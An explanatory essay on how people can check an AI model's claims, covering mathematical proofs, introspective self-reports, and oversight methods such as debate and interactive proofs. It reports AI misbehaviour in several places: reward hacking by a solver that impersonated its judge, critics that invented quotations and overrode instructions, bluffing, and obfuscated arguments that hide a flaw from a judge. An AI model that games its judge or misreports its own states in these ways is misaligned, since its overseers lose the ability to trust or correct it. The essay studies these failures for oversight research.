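Mistakes in the manuscripts came to light within a day. On October 7 OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction on which two others depended. It also revised 14 more, correcting proofs, statements and hypotheses. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that figure is not an estimate of the error rate, because few people could have read much of the collection in a day. The papers can also be hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians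 in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and found the paper unintelligible. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results.

Mathematicians could estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of the manuscripts that have no Lean proof. If they checked 30 and all were correct, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the rest were wrong. The sample should include at most one manuscript from each family, because related manuscripts can share an error, as the first paper and the two that failed with it did.

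Checking the proofs formally would measure the model's reliability, but a wrong proof may be an honest mistake. To learn about honesty, OpenAI could ask the model how confident it is in each proof before anyone tries to formalise it. If the model expressed confidence in proofs but could point out their gaps when asked neutrally, that would be evidence of bluffing.

### Questions about itself that a model can be marked on

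Mathematicians agree on how to check a proof, but there is no agreed way to check whether a model feels pain. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, suggest using a model's own statements as evidence. They don't trust the statements of current models, since a model that writes "I want a glass of water" may only be imitating human text. They propose training a model on questions about itself with known answers, testing it on kinds of question left out of training, and only then asking about experiences and desires.

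| | Training | Test | Final questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept the model applies to itself | Uncertainty, performance | Influence on an answer, internal representation | Desire, pain |
| Example | How accurately can you answer questions on this topic? | Which text in the prompt most influenced your answer? | Do you have things that you want or need? |
| Can researchers mark the answer? | Yes | Partly, with tools for looking inside the model | No |

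They hope the model will learn *introspection*, which means answering from its own internal states rather than from outside sources such as philosophy papers. To encourage this, they would remove information about the model from its training text where possible and prevent it from drawing conclusions by observing its own outputs. They would also ask leading questions in both directions ("You can feel pain, right?" and "You can't feel pain, right?") and compare the answers of many variants of the model.

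To separate introspection from general knowledge, Perez and Long would train a second version of the model on similar questions that don't require introspection, then compare the odds that each version claims to be conscious. If the introspective version says yes 60% of the time and the other 30%, the odds are 1.5 and 0.43, a ratio of 3.5. They would take a ratio above 1 as a sign that introspective evidence favours consciousness. But the ratio could also rise for other reasons, for example if most of the training questions about the model had the answer "yes".

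Perez and Long warn that training could also reward false reports. Users of a romantic chatbot may prefer one that claims to have feelings, and a model might say that it will feel sad unless someone helps it with a task. Conditions are ideal for bluffing because people can't refute such claims and may act on them. Perez and Long suggest discarding any example in which human feedback would reward or penalise such a report. Training could even create the reported state. If it rewards a model both for being truthful and for saying that it has a certain preference, the model can satisfy both only by having the preference.

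### What models can report about their own decisions

*Looking Inward* (2024) was an early test of models' checkable claims about themselves. It trained models to predict how they would respond to a prompt without responding, and found that each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models did. A model could do this by working out its response privately and describing it, which would show nothing about why it responds that way. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controlled for how similar two models' predictions were. On questions about grammar, this similarity largely explained why models seemed to know themselves best.

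Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can describe what drives their choices. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary buyers, each shopping for a different kind of thing. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. Every option had five attributes, such as ceiling height. Each buyer had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute and chose the option with the higher weighted sum. The models saw 50 choices per buyer but never the weights.

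The researchers then worked out from each model's new choices which weights it was using, and asked it in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each attribute. Because the weights were random, the model could not get the answers from common sense or from anything people had written. The table shows the correlation between the reported and actual weights, where 1 is perfect.

| Reports compared with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
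|---|---|---|
| Original model, which had never seen the buyers' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model, also trained on correct reports for other buyers | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New buyers with no trained weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New buyers with no trained weights, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The best result in studies of people is about 0.80. GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in its weights before it was trained on reports and about 55% afterward.

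The last two rows are the closest to Perez and Long's proposal, because training on instilled preferences improved reports about preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled. But the weights in these rows weren't random, so a model that guesses what Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal may make the same guess when it chooses and when it reports. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of decision is the only process they tested. Their experiments also don't test whether the models introspect, because learning the weights might have taught the models to report them as a side effect.

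*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes training models to report a wider range of learned behaviours than earlier work did, with much broader transfer to new behaviours, but leaves open whether the models introspect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text matched or beat the models at predicting one such set of labels, so the models may not have needed to introspect.

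A report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. For instance, a model might judge its uncertainty by how difficult a question looks. Tang, Kim and colleagues call this *causal bypass* in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), and found that ordinary training on self-reports produces it. They also altered values inside the model and trained it to report the altered values, so that relying on a correlated clue would give the wrong answer. This made the reports more accurate, especially on inputs unlike those in training.

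Some claims about belief can also be tested. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for 16 probability judgements and decisions on each of 500 cases in three settings, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They checked whether a single number representing the model's degree of belief could predict its answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked held-out answers correctly in 80% to 95% of comparisons, and the models' stated probabilities were relatively good measures of that number. As with the neutral questions in the MASK benchmark, a checker could make this comparison even if nobody knew the truth, but a consistently insincere model would still pass.

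### Answers that come ready-made

None of these experiments concerned experience, and their results may not extend to it, because people have written so much about pain, fear and consciousness that a model can answer questions about them fluently whatever its internal states are. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this the *gaming problem*, following the philosopher Jonathan Birch, and concludes that the field is far from the reliable introspection that Perez and Long want.

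Developers also train models to give particular answers about their own consciousness. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced statements about consciousness through the training of Pythia and OLMo 2, two model families with published training text and intermediate versions. The stock denial of consciousness was almost absent from the huge body of text the models were first trained on, but common in the small set of example dialogues used to train them as assistants. When Šekrst left out the markers that signal a conversation, the trained models mostly reverted to their earlier way of describing themselves. She concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence about whether a model is conscious than a trained claim to be conscious. The models she tested had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

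*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of such denials in 115 models, treats dishonesty on checkable claims as a reason to doubt uncheckable ones. Whether a model has preferences is testable, so if training makes it deny them falsely, the study asks why anyone should believe what it says about its intentions or safety. Šekrst doesn't go that far, because training against one kind of statement may produce only a narrow habit, like the Chinese models' false answers about Tiananmen Square. In that case, the denials are good grounds for ignoring what the model says about its feelings, but weaker grounds for doubting its other claims.

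Another objection is that a model may answer the two kinds of question in different ways. Training corrects its wrong answers about ceiling height, but nothing corrects its reports about pain. The model could therefore introspect to report ceiling height but rely on human text to report pain, and passing the test on new kinds of checkable question wouldn't rule this out. Perez and Long suggest remedies such as filtering text about consciousness out of the training data, or tagging it so that researchers can ask for answers unlike it. They admit that neither would remove its influence completely, and that a model trained without such text might struggle to discuss consciousness at all.

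Perez and Long also suggest looking inside the model for a state that plausibly corresponds to its report, such as a prediction of low reward when the model says it is in pain. Tang and colleagues' method could then show whether changing that state changes the report. But researchers must first decide which internal state would count as pain. If they could do that, they would have a theory of pain in machines and could look for the state without asking the model. The self-report would still be useful as a second source of evidence, but less useful to people who disagree about the theory, who need it most. Perez and Long accept that someone who believes only living organisms can be conscious will discount every such report.

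### Claims that may never become checkable

The mathematical manuscripts and the reports of experience differ in what could happen next.

| Claim | Who can check it now | What could settle it later |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a Lean proof | Anyone who can run Lean and read the formal statement | Little remains to settle |
| A theorem with a proof in prose | A few specialists, slowly | Formalisation or careful reading |
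| How heavily a model weighs ceiling height | Researchers who can collect enough of its choices | Little remains to settle |
| Why a model gave a particular answer | Researchers, in part | Better tools for looking inside models |
| Whether a model feels anything | Nobody | A theory of consciousness that most experts accept, if there ever is one |

A mathematician can apply the inference to proofs in prose now and correct it later. If she trusts the unformalised manuscripts too much, formalisation will reveal the errors, and she can use their number to judge how much to trust the next release. Someone who trusts a model's reports of experience too much will never discover the mistake this way.

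Waiting is also less useful for claims about experience, because people are already acting on these reports. Šekrst notes that Anthropic has committed to interviewing each model before retiring it and recording the preferences it expresses. Some of those preferences can be checked the way Plunkett and colleagues checked the buyers' weights. To test a stated preference for one kind of work over another, the interviewers can offer the model that choice many times, in different words, and see whether its choices match.

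## Bringing more claims within the checker's reach

Even if a clean record is weak evidence about uncheckable claims, a developer can try to reduce the problem by making more claims checkable. For example, raising the share of claims that the checker can verify from 58% to 80% would lower the highest overall lie rate consistent with a perfect record from 42% to 20%.

In 2021 a commenter on Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* distinguished two kinds of optimism. *Optimism about generalisation*, which the post proposed to test, is the expectation that a system trained on questions people can judge will do as well on questions they can't. *Optimism about scalable oversight* is the expectation that few or no questions will remain beyond people's judgement, because systems trained on easier tasks can help people with harder ones. For instance, they could summarise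 the arguments on both sides of a difficult question, or suggest scientific ideas that people can test directly. The commenter argued, and Christiano agreed, that if honesty failed to carry over from French grammar to French tone, this would count against optimism about generalisation but not against optimism about oversight.

He usually had oversight in mind but thought it would fall short in some cases, so he expected a realistic approach to use both. He thought honest reporting was more likely to carry over than good decisions, because putting what a system knows into words is the same task on every question. People could then use the reports to judge the decisions. For example, if a system reliably reports where a shipment is, a person can use that to evaluate its delivery plan.

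### Splitting a question into parts

Suppose someone wants to know whether a program with 1,000 functions ever sends customers' addresses to an outside server. Nobody can keep the whole program in mind, but a programmer can read one function in five minutes, note what data it receives and where it sends that data, and then combine the notes from all the functions. Reading the whole program this way would take about 83 hours.

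In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Beth Barnes explains how a method called *amplification* could use training to take over most of that work. A model first learns to imitate a person answering small questions. The person then answers a larger question by handing parts of it to the model, and a second model learns to imitate the two of them together. The second model can directly answer a question that previously took two levels of work. Repeating the process would ideally produce a model that answers as a very large, well-organised team of people would.

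Small errors add up in a large team. If the answer about the program depends on all 1,000 notes and each is right 99.9% of the time, the chance that every note is right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

A speaker in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the goal as making sure that every answer people rely on ultimately rests on something a person fully understood. Amplification improves the human judgment that the model simulates, but the model is still a human simulator. It learns what a team of humans and AI assistants would conclude, which is true only where the team would find the truth.

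### Two debaters and one disputed step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two AI systems argue before a judge, and each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to settle the step they disagree about. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI submits a large change to a program, and its opponent claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. The first AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. The opponent disputes a call to a library, the first AI cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can look up the version without reading the rest of the program.

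Repeatedly halving an argument can greatly reduce how much a judge has to check. If an argument has 1,048,576 steps, each of which a person could check, a critic picks the half that contains an error, then does the same with that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, the judge has only one step left to check. This works only if the critic can tell which half contains an error.

According to *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), the original debate proposal included a proof that a judge with modest computing power can get right answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Barnes and Christiano extended this result to NEXP, which includes problems whose answers have proofs too long for anyone to read. In their version, each debater may question a saved copy of the other that doesn't know what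 was said later in the debate, so a debater who makes an ambiguous claim can't choose its meaning later to suit the argument. But both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Arguments too tangled to expose

When Barnes and Christiano tried debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions, dishonest debaters could often build arguments that both sides knew were wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call these *obfuscated arguments*.

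To build such an argument, a debater starts with the answer she has to defend and picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. She argues that the claim implies her answer, then looks for a similar claim to support that one. If her answer is wrong and each claim independently has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that ten such claims are all false is only about one in a thousand. So she probably ends up defending a true claim, and the mistake is in an earlier step, where nobody has noticed it.

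For example, a quick test shows that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has factors, but doesn't find them. A dishonest debater who claims that it has none can pick a number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Her opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't reliably say which without being able to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard and that the opponent's failure to find the flaw therefore means little. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

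An honest argument can also have many steps that all have to hold. A judge then hears one side say that a flaw is unlikely and the other say that there is probably one somewhere. If one step in 1,000 is false, checking 50 steps at random finds a false one only about 5% of the time. Random checks work much better on a robust argument. If the conclusion can be false only when at least 5% of the steps are, then when it is false, 59 random checks find a false step about 95% of the time.

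The judge's own uncertainty makes this worse. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments. Each had about 30 steps before it was half finished, and the largest disagreement over a final step was between near certainty and 96%. They estimated that a judge would often have to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which is probably unreasonable to expect. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small or robust enough for debaters with limited computing power to find its flaws, and that many important decisions don't have such arguments.

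### Estimating where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that a critic no longer has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, gives an answer and splits her argument into parts. The estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then chooses one part and claims that his estimate is too high or too low. She splits that part further, Bob estimates the new parts, and Alice gains if the new estimates move his earlier one in the direction she predicted. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

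Suppose Alice argues for something false in ten steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither of them can tell which. In ordinary debate Bob has to attack one step, and he has a 10% chance of picking the right one. Here he can say that each step is 90% likely to be true and that the conclusion is still false, because he expects exactly one error. If Alice claims that 90% is too low for some step, she gains 0.1 when the step is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she earns

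0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

She therefore gains nothing from an obfuscated argument. If all ten steps were true, the same estimates would be too low, and she would gain 0.1 on any step she chose.

But Bob can also cast doubt on a sound argument by doubting each of its steps a little. If the argument has 1,000 steps that must all hold, a 0.1% doubt about each one is enough for him to claim that the conclusion is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is *stable*. In a stable argument, if each part differs from the truth with probability at most ε, the conclusion differs with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is.

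A chain of ten steps has ρ = 10, because if one step fails, chosen at random, each step fails with probability 1/10 but the conclusion always fails. A conclusion that rests on many separate studies can be sturdier. Suppose 20 out of 30 studies find that a drug works. Five of those 20 would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. If the five are chosen at random, each of the 20 is wrong with probability 1/4, so ρ = 4.

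With a stable argument of depth d, an honest Alice has an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Bob can hold a dishonest Alice's expected reward near or below that amount multiplied by the fraction of her answers that are correct. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, the amount is 1/256, which leaves only a small difference for training to detect. Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q parts, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The theorem treats q as a constant, but a developer would have to supply the computing power.

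The guarantee also assumes that the AI can answer every part correctly if asked, and that the human judgement at the end is right. True claims that have only fragile arguments lose, because the protocol can't distinguish them from false ones. A developer who trained systems this way could at least tell from Alice's average reward whether the training had worked. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the theorem after three of them found a mistake in the original definition of stability.

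### What debate has done for judges

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In early experiments, the debaters read a passage that the judge couldn't see, and Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setup. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) gave the judge the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. Some of the earlier benefit probably came from the judge learning what the passage said, which is easier than judging a claim that stays hard even with all the evidence.

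Results from later experiments with people are encouraging but modest. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy rose by 6.9% after debate but fell by 1.3% after consultancy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments on unfamiliar technologies. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers gave about half of the judges a false general belief about the subject at the start. They also tested AI judges, and the figures below are for those given no such belief.

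| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Change larger than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Consultancy left people's accuracy about where it started, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. But debate's 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. If such a judge is equally good at recognising true and false claims, a verdict of "true" multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only 57.6/42.4, or 1.36. It would take ten independent verdicts of "true" to multiply the odds by 20, and people who read the same debate probably share some mistakes. Votes weighted by each judge's confidence reached 65.3% accuracy. Judges who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of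 100 were right 75% of the time, but they gave only 27.6% of the verdicts. So debate makes these claims easier to judge, but it doesn't let a checker establish whether they are true.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model solve programming and logic problems, a second agree or disagree with its answer, and a weaker model judge. Debate improved the judge's score, an average over right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. In those three pairings, judges approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10 points less often, which reduces the reward for bluffing.

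These experiments don't train the debaters, and training gives debaters a reason to learn to fool the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model both to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions before a weaker judge. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was the remaining share. They also trained the same model without a critic, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell because it learned to write comments impersonating the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete.

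With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak. This stability probably matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who doesn't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training, as in the experiments with weak teachers and strong pupils.

The critic's behaviour was less reassuring. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, and with a weaker judge, it invented quotations. Rewards also outweighed instructions. The researchers told one group of critics to confirm correct solutions, but after training those critics attacked them anyway because agreeing earned less reward. Solvers prompted to mislead stopped doing so because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

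*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that judges performed better in debate as their general ability rose and the debaters' stayed constant. But Elasky and colleagues note that, across that paper's four games, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Honest debaters may have a natural advantage, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for what they believe. Nobody knows whether this advantage would last if models were trained to win debates. Experiments that measured judges' accuracy used questions with known answers, so they don't show whether debate leads judges to the truth on claims that nobody can settle.

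In principle, debate rewards whatever the judge accepts, so a system that predicts the verdict does as well as one that reports the truth. But debate changes how often the verdict and the truth differ. In the vault example, an opponent who knows the diamond is fake can point to a scale showing that it has the wrong weight, and the simulator's answer then loses. If the fake also has the right weight and every other measurement agrees, the opponent can only assert that it is fake, and the judge must decide which story sounds better.

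### Letting tests decide instead of persuasion

Some tests let a checker verify a fact that she can't perceive. Suppose a colour-blind woman holds a red ball and a green one that look the same to her, and a friend claims that their colours differ. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to him again and asks whether she did. If the balls were the same colour, he could only guess, and his chance of being right ten times in a row would be 1/1,024. After ten correct answers she can be confident that the colours differ, even if she doesn't trust him.

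*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies this idea, which computer scientists call an *interactive proof*, to a person questioning a language model. The person accepts a claim only if it passes a series of tests, each with a known limit on how often a false claim can pass. The model's eloquence then has no effect on whether the person accepts the claim. Its answers may still influence the next question, so the limit must hold whatever has been said before.

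A system that said only what the woman would conclude from looking at the balls would fail her test about half the time. The test can expose such a system because she chooses whether to swap the balls, and the friend can tell whether she did only if his claim is true. She could not set up a similar test for a claim about what Julius Caesar had for breakfast.

### Forecasts that cannot both be right

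A checker can also look for contradictions. Suppose a system gives a 40% chance that next year's wheat harvest will exceed 30 million tonnes and a 55% chance that it will exceed 35 million. Any harvest above 35 million is also above 30 million, so the second probability shouldn't be higher than the first. At least one of them is off by 7.5 points or more, and a checker can work this out a year before the harvest. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr used checks of this kind on AI models in 2023.

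If the system had said 55% and 40%, the check would have found no error, even if the right figures were 10% and 5%. The check can show that answers contain an error, but not that they are correct. This is still true when the system answers more questions. Suppose it answers yes or no to whether the harvest will exceed each of ten amounts. Of the 1,024 possible sets of answers, 11 are consistent, and only one of those is true. The check rules out the 1,013 inconsistent sets but can't tell which of the 11 is true.

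Christiano suggests training for coherence on questions whose answers people can't check. For French tone, a developer could penalise a claimed tone that seems implausible given the literal meaning, or ask about the same phrase in several contexts and compare the descriptions. He argued in the comments that each further check rules out more ways of answering badly. Eventually only a small set of policies remains that would pass any number of checks, and telling the truth may be the easiest of these to learn. To stay coherent, a system has to learn much of what people mean by words such as "angry" and "sad", which is also most of what it needs to answer honestly.

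The commenter replied that honesty would still be badly underdetermined, because a completely honest policy would pass the checks, but so would a coherent one that is often inaccurate, and every policy in between. He thought researchers had already seen what happens when they reward plausible answers, and gave such training a less than 1% chance of working without any help from transfer. Christiano answered that nobody had really tried it, since careless raters also don't ask several questions and compare the answers. Wen and colleagues' later results fit the commenter's view better, since their models learned to defend wrong answers with more consistent arguments. But their evaluators had only a few minutes, so this wasn't the thorough checking Christiano had in mind.

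Both agreed that consistency becomes powerful when it ties an unknown answer to known ones. If farmers planted 5 million hectares and each hectare yields 6 tonnes, the harvest must be 30 million tonnes. A checker who has verified both numbers can reject any other total. If she hasn't verified the yield, a system that claimed 40 million tonnes could make its answers consistent by raising its claimed yield to 8 tonnes. Christiano acknowledged this as a weakness compared with amplification, which would correct the total to fit the parts. The commenter doubted that the parts people can check often fully determine the answer.

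The human simulator is especially hard to catch in a contradiction because it describes the world as one person believes it to be. If a thief has replaced the diamond with a perfect fake, the simulator will answer that the diamond is in the vault, that the camera shows a diamond and that nobody has broken in. These answers are as consistent with each other as the true ones are.

Christiano and colleagues also considered comparing answers across many situations, as the later proposal to penalise sudden changes does. A simulator would have no information about which situations the checker would compare, so keeping all its answers consistent might take more computation than telling the truth. However, they suspected that some deceptive strategy would always pass, since otherwise the checks would establish the truth on their own. Finding such a strategy might also take little computation, because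 it depends mainly on how people think. They considered this objection far from conclusive and left the question open.

### Claims that stay out of reach

Each of these methods needs something a person can eventually judge. Barnes and Christiano suggest there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step and by learning patterns from data, and debate is designed for the first. An experienced doctor may be 90% sure of a diagnosis after seeing thousands of patients but be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check line by line. Models trained on large amounts of data probably have a lot of this kind of knowledge. A checker can sometimes compare such judgements with later outcomes, but can't verify the reasons behind them.

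Claims that depend on a long chain of delicate steps also remain unverified, even if they are true and the system knows it. The system loses under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rules when it argues for such claims, so training doesn't reward it for making them. Other claims are out of reach because people would judge the final step wrongly, and a debater does best by exploiting that mistake. If people always misjudge a certain kind of evidence, splitting a question into parts only brings them to that evidence sooner.

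Some claims have no final step to judge. An opponent has nothing to point to when a fake passes every measurement, or when a model reports that it is in pain. A checker could ask the model whether the pain is getting worse, what relieves it and whether it would accept a harder task to avoid it, and then compare the answers. But a model can learn to give consistent answers to such questions from human writing.
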